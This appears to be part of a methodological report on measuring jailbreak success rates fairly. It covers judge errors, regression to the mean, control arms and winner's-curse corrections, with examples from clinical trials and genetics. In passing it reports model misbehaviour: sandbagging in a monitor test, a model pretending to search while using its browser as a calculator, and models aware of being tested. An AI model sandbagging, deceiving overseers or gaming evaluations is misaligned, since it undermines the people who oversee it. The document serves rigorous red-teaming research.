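The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in some places and 6,442 in another. The first is probably right, because it is the sum of the 2,370 responses the researchers labeled themselves and the 4,272 they paid others to label. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, so either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It is more likely the percentages, since the paper also reports that the lowest harm ratings were the most common. In that case, only about 22% of the first judge's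 flags in this sample were correct. This doesn't affect the near-chance accuracy of the other four judges, which comes from the balanced sample.

The result depends on how the researchers chose the responses. They left out everything the first judge considered safe, including most of the obvious refusals, so the other judges saw mainly difficult cases. "Coin flip" therefore fairly describes how well the judges tell real successes from false ones among responses another judge has flagged, but not their accuracy on all responses. Accuracy on flagged responses matters more to red teams, because every success they report is a flagged response.

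In one comparison, correcting for these errors changed which attack looked best. Best-of-N, an attack that tries many random changes to a request's letters and capitals, had the highest success rate according to the automated judge. It fell to last place when the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that were real successes. That correction may be too harsh, because when several responses to one request are flagged, the chance that at least one is a real success is higher than the chance for any single response. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request, and finds that a single flag for Best-of-N is very little evidence of a real success.

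*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion about repeated attempts. Two people checked 400 responses that a judge had flagged. The flags were correct 59% of the time when the attack had a single attempt, and 54% of the time when only one of many responses to a request was flagged. For one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, correction lowered the share of requests with at least one success in 50 attempts only from 65% to 62%, because most successful requests had several flagged responses. The corrected rate for a single attempt was 25%, so most of the benefit of repetition seemed real. That 25% may be too high, since multiplying the original 32% by the 59% accuracy of the flags gives 19%.

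This correction works well only if the judge's errors on one request are mostly independent. If half of the judge's flags are wrong at random, ten flagged responses to a request will almost certainly include a real success. But if the judge mistakes a certain kind of refusal for a success, and the target gives that refusal every time, all ten flags may be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges were much less accurate on some requests than on others, so the corrected figures probably overstate the benefit of repetition.

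Asking several judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests in the audit, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When three judges were wrong about a response, the fourth was right as little as 17% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the fourth would have been right about half the time.

### What studies count as a success

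Judges sometimes disagree because they differ on what should count as harm, rather than because one has made an error. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm, 23 used a definition from earlier work, 18 left the decision to the model that judged the responses, and only five developed their own (some papers did more than one). In many studies, the choice of judge therefore also determines what the attack success rate measures.

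The choice of judge can reverse which model looks safer. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, one attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Llama 2 and 5.0% against Llama 3 according to human labels, which is no clear difference. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, making Llama 3 look safer, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, making Llama 3 look less safe. The classifier had missed many of Llama 3's responses to requests for misinformation, and the moderation tool had flagged many of the model's refusals to help with bombs or other weapons.

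The success rate also depends on the cutoff. When GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. Both conventions appear in the literature. Wan and colleagues caution that their labels came from one person, whose criteria others might not share. For requests about weapons or hacking, for instance, the labeler counted any steps toward the goal as harmful, even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly cause harm.

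### Judge errors that survive a rerun

Running an attack again removes some judge errors but not others. Suppose a team has 1,000 harmless responses, each to a different request, and a judge wrongly flags 100 of them. The team keeps those 100 requests and checks them again. The table shows how many would still look like successes, depending on what caused the errors and assuming the human labels are correct.

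| Cause of the error | Same responses, judged again | New responses, same judge | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in each verdict | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wording of one particular response | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Something all responses to the request share | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Judge errors from chance mostly disappear on a second check, just as lucky successes do. Errors caused by the wording of one response remain if the team only reruns the judge, but mostly disappear when the target responds again. Errors caused by something all the responses share remain after both kinds of rerun, so a team that relies on reruns would conclude that these false successes are real and highly repeatable.

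*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* contains an example of an error that reruns would probably not remove. One attack translated each request into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the responses back into English. Its success rate was the highest of the eight attacks under a check for refusal phrases (96.0%) and the lowest under the AI judge (2.7%). The researchers read 50 of the final responses from one model and found that 31 only repeated the request in English. The model had apparently treated the request as something to translate. Such a response contains no refusal, so the phrase check would count it as a success every time.

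Only human labels or a different judge that doesn't share the mistake can reveal this kind of error. The final judge should also be separate from any judge whose scores guided the search, because the search may learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Scoring the winner with the same judge then has the same problem as reusing a test set.

Running the same requests without the attack and scoring them with the same judge removes only part of the problem. If the judge wrongly flags 10% of harmless responses with or without the attack, the errors largely cancel out, though they make a real gain look slightly smaller. But if the attack produces garbled text that raises the false-positive rate from 10% to 30%, it will appear to add 20 percentage points to the success rate even when the model never complies, and it will do so again in every rerun.

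## Fresh baselines and control groups, as in clinical trials

Clinical trials have the same problem with patients that red teams have with prompts. A painkiller trial enrolls people whose pain is high at screening. Some of them are having an unusually bad week and would soon feel better without treatment. Trial designers have several ways to avoid crediting the drug with this improvement, and most of these methods also work for prompts.

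### Why patients improve in every arm

*Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why pain tends to fall in all of a trial's arms (the groups that receive different treatments, such as a drug and a placebo). Guidelines suggest enrolling people whose pain is at least 4 out of 10, and people are more likely to look for a trial when their pain is worse than usual. The higher the minimum, the more regression to the mean affects the results.

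Placebo effects add to the improvement. Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of osteoarthritis trials that attributed an average of 75% of the pain relief to something other than the specific action of the treatment. The share ranged from 47% for steroid injections to 91% for rinsing the joint. That share may include natural fluctuations as well as placebo effects, so it doesn't measure how much regression to the mean alone contributed.

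A trial with one arm can't separate regression to the mean from the effect of treatment. In *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes*, Troy (2020) imagines a hypothetical trial of a cell therapy for multiple sclerosis in 50 patients who score 6 or more on a ten-point disability scale. Their average falls from 7.25 to 6.75, which doctors would consider a meaningful improvement. But with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.7 between repeat measurements, the expected fall from regression alone is 0.59, so the trial gives no sign that the therapy works. The formula for the expected fall assumes a bell curve, which scores on a ten-point scale only roughly follow.

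Troy also reviewed 26 recent papers on early cell therapy trials. Nine reported trials that measured a numerical outcome repeatedly with no control group. Only two of the nine used a cutoff on such an outcome to choose patients, so the problem is probably milder in the other seven.

Kerr, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of seizure frequency reduction in clinical trial participants*, looked for regression to the mean in 11 epilepsy trials that had a placebo arm. Patients must have a minimum number of seizures to enter these trials, so they can qualify during a temporary increase. If many did, those who barely qualified should improve the most, whether they received the treatment or the placebo.

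| Where patients with fewer seizures at baseline improved more | Trials | Drug's advantage over placebo among those patients |
|---|---|---|
| In neither arm | 6 | About the same |
| In both arms | 2 | About the same |
| In the placebo arm only | 1 | Smaller |
| In the drug arm only | 2 | Larger |

Three of the 11 trials therefore fit what regression predicts. Kerr and colleagues used significance tests to sort the trials but didn't correct for the number of tests, so some trials may belong in a different row. Regression could also have affected patients in the other eight trials, regardless of how many seizures they had. In the trial where only the placebo arm showed the pattern, the drug worked so well that regression could add little to its effect.

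A strong attack can reach the same kind of ceiling. If an attack succeeds on 95% of any set of prompts, its true gain over a control group is 78 points on prompts that failed once, because 16.7% of those would have succeeded without the attack. On prompts that failed ten times, its true gain is 91 points.

### A second baseline after screening

Chen and colleagues recommend a run-in period, in which researchers measure each patient several times before treatment begins. The equivalent for a red team is a fresh baseline. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the team would rerun all 750 refused prompts without the attack. The resulting 16.7% success rate replaces the 0% baseline and cuts the attack's measured gain from 30 percentage points to 13.3.

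This works only if the team keeps every prompt, whatever its result in the second run. Epilepsy trials often exclude patients at this stage. Patients who qualify on past records must have enough seizures again during a monitored baseline period, and Kerr and colleagues note that a growing number fail this second check. Those who pass can still include people whose bad spell lasted through both periods, and these people's seizures may become less frequent once treatment begins.

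A red team makes the same mistake if it drops the 125 prompts that succeeded in the second run and reports a 0% baseline for the other 625. About 12.5% of those would succeed on a third unchanged run, so the second screening removes only a quarter of the artifact.

Averaging the selection run into the baseline also leaves part of the bias. The selection run gives 0% and the fresh run gives 16.7%, so their average is 8.3%. The attack then appears to add 21.7 points, and half of the original bias remains. Averaging four fresh runs with the selection run gives a baseline of 13.3% and leaves a fifth of the bias. More fresh runs reduce the bias but never remove it, so the team should use the selection run only to choose the prompts.

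Even a fresh baseline is measured at a different time from the attack. If the team reruns the refused prompts on Monday and tests the attack on Tuesday, an update on Monday night will look like part of the attack's effect. If the update cuts every prompt's success probability by a fifth, the attack might succeed only 27.2% of the time. Its measured gain would then be 10.5 points, even though it adds about as much as it did before the update.

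### A control arm and random assignment

A concurrent control arm solves the timing problem because both groups are tested over the same period. The team randomly splits the 750 refused prompts into two groups of 375, then runs one group with the attack and the other without it, in shuffled order. On average, about 113 prompts succeed with the attack and 63 without it. The difference is again 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 points either way. Regression to the mean raises the success rate equally in both groups, so it cancels out, as does any change in the target that affects both groups equally.

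Random assignment prevents the team from using the attack only on the prompts that look most promising. Chance can still put more of the easy prompts in one group, especially in a small study. Trials reduce this risk by sorting patients into bands by baseline score and then randomizing within each band. A red team could similarly sort prompts by type of request, such as fraud or weapons, and randomize within each type.

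Patients usually can't receive both treatments at once, but a team can run the same prompt under both conditions, so the two groups don't differ in their prompts. The next table assumes that the attack cuts every prompt's chance of failing by 16%, which gives the 30% success rate in the example.

| Design | Total runs | 95% interval around 13.3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 375, one run per prompt | 750 | ± 6.0 |
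| 375 prompts, one run under each condition | 750 | ± 5.5 |
| 750 prompts, one run under each condition | 1,500 | ± 3.9 |
| Two groups of 375, ten runs per prompt | 7,500 | ± 3.0 |
| 750 prompts, five runs under each condition | 7,500 | ± 1.7 |

Testing each prompt under both conditions narrows the interval only a little with 750 runs in total, because most of the uncertainty comes from luck in single runs. Much of that luck averages out over 7,500 runs, leaving differences between prompts as the main source of uncertainty in the two-group design. Testing every prompt both ways then nearly halves the interval.

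The control condition must also match the attack in everything except the part under test. Chen and colleagues recommend that pain trials have three arms, which receive the treatment, a placebo or no treatment. For an attack that rewrites requests, the equivalents are the attack, a neutral rewording and an exact repeat. In the earlier example where wording accounted for a third of the variance, comparing the three arms would show that 8.3 points of the gain come from trying any new wording and 13.3 from the attack's particular method. Each arm needs the same number of attempts and the same rule for retrying errors.

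### Blinding, baseline adjustment and a registered plan

In a blinded assessment, the people who measure the outcome don't know which treatment a patient received. A red team can do the same by shuffling the responses from both conditions and showing the judge only the original request and the response, without the attack text. This prevents the judge from favoring a response because an attack produced it. Blinding doesn't help when the response itself reveals the attack, as garbled text can, so the team also needs human labels for a sample from each condition.

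Baseline adjustment uses each patient's starting score to make the comparison between arms more precise. The usual method, analysis of covariance, predicts the final score from the starting score and the treatment. The selection run can't provide useful starting scores because all 750 prompts have the same result. The team would need fresh baseline runs, and in the example, five per prompt would narrow the interval only from 6.0 to about 5.7 points. Using those 3,750 runs to test each prompt under both conditions would help far more.

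Subtracting each prompt's baseline result from its later result instead would widen the interval to about 7.1 points with one fresh baseline run per prompt, because it adds the random variation of a second run. Troy also warns that reporting changes from baseline doesn't remove regression, and neither adjustment can replace a control arm.

In a registered analysis plan, researchers publicly record what they will compare, and how, before they know the results. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, registered predictions of how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT. They filed the first version on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, and revised it on April 20, after improving their method but before looking at the outcomes.

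After seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found two mistakes that had both favored their method. They had miscalculated a rival method's predictions and had copied one earlier error rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The corrections reduced their method's wins over the rival from eight of nine categories to six and raised the *P* value from 0.006 to 0.047. They therefore say this result no longer counts as confirmation of their hypothesis.

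The plan let readers see how much the corrections mattered, though it didn't prevent the mistakes. Registering a plan also makes it harder to try several comparisons and report only the best. But it can't fix a bad design. If a team registers a comparison with the selection run, the result will still contain the full artifact.

### Cross-fitting

A team that has already run every prompt more than once may not need new baseline runs. Cross-fitting lets it use all the runs it has without letting any run both select a prompt and measure it. In the example, it works as follows:

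1. Run all 1,000 prompts twice without the attack, as runs A and B. Then run the 875 prompts that failed at least once with the attack.
2. Take the 750 prompts that failed in run A. Use their results in run B as the baseline, and subtract this from their success rate with the attack.
3. Take the 750 prompts that failed in run B, and use run A as the baseline in the same way.
4. Average the two differences.

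On average, the baseline is 16.7% in both directions and the estimated effect is 13.3 points. Using both directions narrows the 95% interval for the baseline rate from about ±2.7 points to ±2.0. A team with ten runs per prompt could select on nine and measure on the tenth, then repeat until each run has served as the baseline once.

The two directions select slightly different prompts, with 625 in common, so the result describes prompts that fail a single run rather than one fixed list. The method also assumes that luck in run A is unrelated to luck in run B, which would be false if the runs shared stored responses.

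### A filter for noisy test problems

OpenAI uses a related method to test whether a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its written reasoning. In some tests, the model attempts each problem 30 times with an intervention and 30 times without it. The tests use only problems on which the intervention makes the behavior more common, because otherwise the monitor has nothing to detect. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how selecting problems this way had distorted earlier results.

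The original rule kept any problem with a measured increase. If an intervention had no effect, about half of the problems would still pass by luck. A stricter rule could require the increase to be at least 1.96 times its standard error. This would remove most of the false cases, but the measured effects of those that passed would be greatly exaggerated, because they would come from the same runs used to select them.

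The new filter, released in April 2026, randomly splits the 30 runs in each condition into groups of 18 and 12. It applies the strict rule to the 18. If the problem passes and the other 12 runs also show an increase, the filter calculates the monitor's score from those 12.

That last condition brings back some of the bias. If a behavior occurs half the time on a problem with or without the intervention, the true effect is zero. When such a problem passes the strict rule on all 30 runs per condition, its measured effect averages about 30 points. With the split, the effect in the held-back runs averages zero, but the average rises to about 19 points after the filter discards cases where those runs show no increase. Guan and colleagues need this condition because their score is meaningful only when the effect is positive. A red team estimating a success rate doesn't need it and should keep negative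 results.

The filter also never swaps the two parts, so 18 of the 30 runs are not used in the final estimate. This makes it closer to simple sample splitting than to full cross-fitting, but it still corrected a misleading result in a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. The monitor had seemed to get worse late in a training run. By then the intervention had almost stopped affecting the model, and the original rule was keeping mostly problems whose increases were due to chance. With the new filter, fewer than 10% of problems qualified from about step 600 onward, too few to report a score. Guan and colleagues also read samples from before and after the drop and found that many of the later wrong answers were not the ones the test had hinted at.

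### Running old and new models on the same conversations

For GPT-5.5, OpenAI used a form of concurrent control on real conversations. It sampled past conversations with GPT-5.4 and had GPT-5.5 rewrite the final reply, as in the earlier estimate for ordinary use. An automated judge then looked for disallowed content and deception. OpenAI had not picked the conversations for their failures, so regression to the mean shouldn't change the average rate.

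OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same, so the rates of bad replies should have matched the original rates, apart from chance. In some categories they differed, and OpenAI took this as evidence of bias in its estimates.

The gap between a model's original and new replies shows how much rerunning the conversations alone changes the result. Suppose GPT-5.4's original replies broke a policy 40 times per 100,000 and its new replies 25 times. If GPT-5.5 also scores 25, it appears 38% safer than GPT-5.4's original replies but no safer than its new ones. The second comparison is fairer because both sets of replies come from the same process. If the team had selected only conversations that went badly, the gap would also include regression to the mean, and comparing against the rerun would correct for both.

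Williams and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. One behavior they tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. They predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the 21-fold error came from differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), treats this as encouraging, because making a simulation more realistic is easier than forecasting how users will change.

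Coding agents are harder to rerun because they change files and use outside services. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI had another model simulate the responses of those services. When GPT-5.4 was used to tell an original session from a simulated one, it picked the original 52.5% of the time, close to chance. OpenAI then ran GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 from the same starting points. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, but nearly all cases were minor, and the more serious ones occurred at a rate of 0.01% for both models.

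OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rates directly with GPT-5.5's to avoid bias from the simulation. It also reported that GPT-5.5's original and simulated rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. The comparison could still be unfair if the simulation is less realistic for one model than for the other.

The test of GPT-6 Astra shows one way this can happen. On the same 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53%. If the flags in the two sets were independent, the 95% interval for the reduction would be about 30% to 69%. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This is like a drug trial in which more patients in one arm have guessed what they are taking. When OpenAI left out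 tasks where either model showed such awareness, the reduction was 57%, so awareness that the models wrote down doesn't explain the difference, though unwritten awareness still could.

### Where prompts differ from patients

Prompts are easier to retest than patients. In a crossover trial, each patient receives both treatments in turn, with a break between them for the first to wear off. Chen and colleagues note that this doesn't work for treatments with lasting effects. A model normally starts each new conversation with no trace of the last one, so a team can test the same prompt under both conditions as often as its budget allows.

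Some products carry information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI describes a safeguard for GPT-6 Astra that combines safety signals from several conversations, and it trained the model to be more cautious with users whom its systems flag as high-risk. If a team sends all its attacks from one account, early attempts could make later ones fail. Using a separate account for each of the two conditions wouldn't solve this, because the account with more suspicious prompts might face stricter treatment. Testers should turn such safeguards off if they are testing only the model, and start each attempt from an equally clean account if they are testing the whole product.

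Models can also change during a study without notice. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category of misbehavior varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed when a new model replaced the old one. Some of that variation came from new system prompts and other adjustments, and user behavior may have shifted too. Alternating the two conditions throughout the study, rather than running all of one first, protects the comparison against most such changes.

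Random assignment makes the two groups of prompts comparable but not representative of ordinary use. Williams and colleagues tested how well OpenAI's sets of past failures predicted whether misbehavior would become more or less common in real use. Across 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these selected sets predicted the direction correctly in seven, and simulations based on ordinary conversations did so in 12. Three of the selected sets' six misses were in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score on the selected set, so the set couldn't predict any change. Thirteen cases are few, but they suggest that even a fair comparison on selected prompts can be a poor guide to ordinary use.

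Attackers also adapt, whereas diseases don't usually respond to the design of a trial. The security firm Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1,810 attacks from competitions held in early 2026, before either model's release. OpenAI reports estimated success rates within 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The test fairly measures how well each model resists those attacks, but people attacking Astra directly might find others that work better. To measure that, a team could randomly assign attackers to the old or new model, give them equal time and attempts, and count how many reach their goals. Each attacker's whole effort would then count as one result, so the study would need many attackers, not just many prompts.

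## Replication and shrinkage, as in genetic association studies

Geneticists search through far more candidates than red teams do, so the winner's curse affects them more. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) tests hundreds of thousands or millions of variants, which are places where people's DNA differs, to see whether carriers are more likely to have a disease or differ on a trait such as height. The strongest results are usually inflated. Geneticists deal with this by measuring the chosen variants again in new people (replication) or by pulling the original estimates towards a more typical value (shrinkage). Red teams can use the same methods on their best attacks.

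### Why a strict threshold inflates effects

If a study tested a million variants and none had any effect, about 50,000 would still give a *P* value below 0.05. Geneticists therefore usually require a *P* value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. To pass, a measured effect must be at least 5.45 times its standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the measurement.

This keeps out most false discoveries, but it also means that a modest real effect can pass only with the help of luck. Let μ be a variant's true effect and *c* the threshold, both in standard errors, and count only effects in one direction. Among results that pass, the average overstatement is

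φ(*c* − μ) / (1 − Φ(*c* − μ)),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the share of its area to the left of a point. The denominator is the chance of passing. The table uses *c* = 5.45.

| True effect | Chance of passing | Average measured effect if it passes | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 | 2% | 5.82 | 69% |
| 4.45 | 16% | 5.98 | 34% |
| 5.45 | 50% | 6.25 | 15% |
| 6.45 | 84% | 6.74 | 4% |
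| 7.45 | 98% | 7.51 | 1% |

*Estimating the Total Number of Susceptibility Variants Underlying Complex Diseases* (So, Yip and Sham, 2010) notes that the bias is worst when a study has little power to detect an effect and the threshold is extreme. Both are common in GWAS. A red team faces the same conditions when it runs hundreds of attacks a few times each and keeps only those with very high scores.

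Replication became the standard safeguard. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability* (Palmer and Pe'er, 2017) describes the usual design, in which a discovery study narrows about a million variants to between ten and a thousand, and a second study measures those in different people. Luck in the discovery study can't bias the second study's estimates, because the variants were chosen without data from the new people.

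### Ten variants linked to psoriasis

Zhou and Wright (2015), in *The projack*, illustrate the effect with a study of psoriasis, a skin disease. The original study compared 1,350 patients with 1,400 other people on about 480,000 genetic variants. The replication had 5,000 people in each group. The results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of disease between people with different versions of a variant. An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

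Zhou and Wright list ten of the strongest variants, and all ten had odds ratios closer to 1 in the replication. Five of them were:

| Nearest gene | Original effect, in standard errors | Original odds ratio | Replication odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HLA-B* | 15.3 | 2.79 | 2.64 |
| *UBLCP1* | 6.2 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| *IL23R* | 5.1 | 1.35 | 1.13 |
| *STAT2* | 4.3 | 1.68 | 1.34 |
| *SMARCA4* | 4.2 | 1.37 | 1.09 |

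The strongest variant's estimated effect barely changed, because it was far enough ahead to stand out without luck. On the logarithmic scale that geneticists use for odds ratios, it kept 95% of its original effect, while the other nine kept about 61% on average. The *STAT2* and *SMARCA4* variants had similar original evidence, but the first kept 56% of its effect and the second only 27%. A formula that uses only the original results can't predict such differences, so it can be right on average but not for every variant.

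Zhou and Wright warn that inflated estimates also lead researchers to plan replications that are too small. The required sample size is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the effect size. For the *SMARCA4* variant, a replication planned around the original estimate would have needed about 13 times as many people to have its intended chance of success.

### Correcting for the threshold

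Conditional likelihood corrects a measured effect using only its value and the threshold. The corrected estimate is the true effect that would make the measured value most likely, given that the result passed. With a one-sided threshold, this is the true effect at which passing results have an average measured value equal to the one observed. Reading the first table backwards therefore corrects a measured effect of 6.25 to 5.45 and one of 5.82 to 3.45.

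Those two results differ by less than half a standard error, but their corrected values differ by two standard errors. Close to the threshold, weak and strong effects produce almost the same measurements, so small chance differences in the measurements cause large differences in the correction. Versions of the correction described by So and colleagues average over the possible true effects, instead of taking the most likely one, to try to reduce the typical error.

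The problem is even clearer with attacks. Suppose a team runs each attack ten times and keeps those with at least six successes. Conditional likelihood gives an estimated success rate of 61% for an attack that succeeded seven times, but 0% for one that succeeded six times. The second estimate is 0% because a very weak attack that reached six successes would almost certainly have exactly six. If the team runs each attack once and keeps the successes, the method can't give an estimate, because every kept attack has the same result whatever its success probability.

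Conditional likelihood also doesn't account for the other candidates. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner’s Curse*, distinguish selection bias, which comes from applying a threshold, from ranking bias, which comes from picking the top of a list. Conditional likelihood corrects only for selection bias. When a team reports the best of 200 attacks, its estimate is affected mainly by ranking bias.

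### Using the results of all the candidates

Empirical Bayes methods use every result, including those that didn't pass. They first estimate a prior, the distribution of true effects across all the candidates, and then combine it with each candidate's own result.

Tweedie's formula does this without estimating the prior directly. If *z* is a measured effect in standard errors and *p*(*z*) is the density of measured effects across all candidates, then

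expected true effect = *z* + slope of log *p*(*z*) at *z*.

In practice, researchers sort the measured effects into narrow bins, fit a smooth curve to the counts and take its slope. Above the center, the slope is usually negative, so the estimate is lower than the measurement. This happens because ordinary candidates are far more common than exceptional ones, the same explanation Galton gave for very tall men.

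If the true effects follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*, then *p* is a bell curve with variance 1 + *s*². Its log slope is −*z*/(1 + *s*²), so the formula gives *z* × *s*²/(1 + *s*²). The factor *s*²/(1 + *s*²) is *h*², the same share of real variation that determined how much of a winning attack's lead was genuine. If the curve has a long, flat tail, its log slope there is close to zero and the formula leaves extreme results nearly unchanged, as it should for a variant like the one near *HLA-B*.

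A bootstrap correction estimates the bias by simulating it. The version by Forde and colleagues adds fresh random noise to every measured effect and ranks the results again. The candidate now in first place probably received favorable noise, which makes its simulated value higher than its original value. The difference estimates the bias at first place. Repeating this for every rank and smoothing the results gives a correction to subtract from each original measurement.

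The bootstrap can remove too little of the bias because it treats luck in the original measurements as real differences between candidates. If all candidates are equally good and the noise follows a bell curve, the correction removes only about 71% of the winner's bias. Zhou and Wright found that an earlier bootstrap program left substantial bias on simulated data with no real effects. Their own method repeatedly ranks the candidates on most of the data and measures them on the rest, much like cross-fitting, and it left almost none.

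### How well the corrections worked

Forde and colleagues tested these methods on simulated studies of a million variants and on real data from UK Biobank, a large health database. They split the UK Biobank participants at random into two halves of about 166,000 people each. They looked for variants associated with body mass index, height and type 2 diabetes in one half and used the other half to check the corrected estimates, then swapped the halves.

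Conditional likelihood often produced larger errors than no correction at all, and it tended to overcorrect results near the threshold. The bootstrap reduced the typical error by about 15% on average in the main simulations. In the real data on body mass index and height, it reduced the typical error by roughly 23% (about 40% in mean squared error). Several empirical Bayes methods performed similarly, and Forde and colleagues don't name one method as the best overall.

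The diabetes data show that corrections can fail when there are few independent results. One half of the data contained 31 significant variants, but many were close together in the genome and tended to be inherited together, so chance pushed their estimated effects in the same direction. In the other half, 29 of the 31 had larger estimated effects than in the first, and every correction made the estimates worse. Forde and colleagues suggest having at least 30 independent significant results before relying on these methods.

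Palmer and Pe'er used a form of conditional likelihood to estimate how many replications should have succeeded across the field. Of the 332 papers they collected on traits such as height, 100 contained enough information to analyze. Based on the original effect sizes, 91% of 1,652 results should have replicated at *P* < 0.05, but only 48% did. Correcting the effect sizes with their method lowered the expected share to 54%.

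Two problems explained the remaining gap. Some papers looked for the variants in people of different ancestry, where the same variant may be inherited with different neighboring variants. Others reported one overall sample size even though data for some variants were missing. Only 39 of the original 332 papers (12%) avoided both problems and had usable data. In those papers, the correction predicted 458 successful replications out of 707, and 457 occurred. This close match supports the correction, although Palmer and Pe'er acknowledge that the two problems could be proxies for other differences between the papers.

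The method can predict totals this well and still do badly in the tests by Forde and colleagues, because errors in individual estimates can cancel out in a total. A red team could use a correction to predict how many of its 50 best attacks will work again, without relying on it for any single attack. To avoid the equivalent reporting problems, the team would also need to replicate the attacks on the same version of the target and record how many runs of each attack finished.

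### Shrinking an attack's success rate

Attacks produce counts of successes, so the beta distribution from the earlier examples is a convenient prior. If success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, and an attack succeeds *s* times in *n* runs, its expected success rate on the next run is

(*a* + *s*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*).

This works as though the team had already seen *a* successes and *b* failures before the first run. The next table uses the earlier prior, with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.5, so its average is 25%.

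| Successes | Measured rate | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 1 | 0% | 16.7% |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 78.6% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 79.2% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 88.7% |

The estimate of 50% after one success matches the rate at which successful prompts succeeded again in the example of 1,000 prompts. Because the mean μ is *a*/(*a* + *b*) and the repeat correlation ρ is 1/(*a* + *b* + 1), the estimate, (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1), equals the repeat rate, μ + ρ(1 − μ). Shrinkage is therefore the same calculation as regression to the mean, used to correct the estimate in advance for how the selected group will change.

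The estimate is also a weighted average of the measured rate and the overall mean, with a weight of *n*/(*n* + *a* + *b*) on the measured rate. That weight is 1/3 after one run and 5/6 after ten. Shrinkage never changes the order of attacks that have the same number of runs, but it can reorder attacks with different numbers of runs, which is why 9 out of 10 ranks slightly above 5 out of 5.

When the prior is correct, the estimates need no further adjustment for how the team picked the winner. In an earlier example, 200 attacks averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the best scored about 63% in ten runs but had a true rate of about 37%. A beta prior with *a* = 3 and *b* = 12 has that average and spread, and it shrinks 63% to (3 + 6.3)/25, which is also about 37%.

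A team can calculate the prior from repeated runs of its own attacks by estimating μ and ρ, then setting *a* + *b* to 1/ρ − 1 and *a* to μ(*a* + *b*). The estimate for any one attack is still very uncertain. After a single success under the prior in the table, the 95% range for the attack's success probability is about 6% to 94%.

Hu and Tang tested a similar form of shrinkage in their prompt-search experiments, using a bell-curve model. With 16 test items, the measured lead of each round's winner over the average candidate was 5.0 points too high. After shrinkage based on the search's own logs, the average lead was within 0.6 points of the result on held-out items. However, the amount of shrinkage calculated from any single search was imprecise.

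### When shrinkage misleads

A prior based on few prompts can be badly wrong. Suppose a team runs 20 prompts twice each, the true average success rate is 25%, and the true correlation between repeat runs, ρ, is 1/3. Usually, between two and eight prompts will succeed on one run and fail on the other. Even if the team knew the average exactly, its estimate of ρ could then be anywhere from 0 to 0.73. For a prompt that succeeded in a single run, the estimated success rate could be anywhere from 25% to 80%.

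A prior based only on selected attacks is worse, because more data won't fix it. Suppose 200 attacks all work 20% of the time, and the team runs each ten times but saves only those with at least five successes. About seven attacks will remain, with an average score of 52%. Shrinking their scores towards that average leaves them near 52%, because the saved data omit the 193 worse results. Teams therefore need to keep the results of every attack they tried. If storage or secrecy is a concern, the number of runs and successes for each attack is enough for this calculation.

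The shape of the prior matters too. In the earlier case where half of the prompts never work and half work 50% of the time, the average and repeat correlation match those of the beta prior in the table. Any prompt that succeeds at least once must belong to the working half, so its true rate is 50%. But after ten runs, the beta formula estimates 12.5% for a prompt that succeeded once and 87.5% for one that succeeded every time. A histogram of each prompt's success rate over many runs would reveal the two groups.

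Outliers can distort the prior in the other direction. In Hu and Tang's data, a few rewritten instructions were extremely bad, which made the candidates look more varied than most of them were. The bell-curve model therefore overestimated how much of the winner's lead was real. Using the actual distribution of effects roughly halved the error in predicting how much of the lead would remain.

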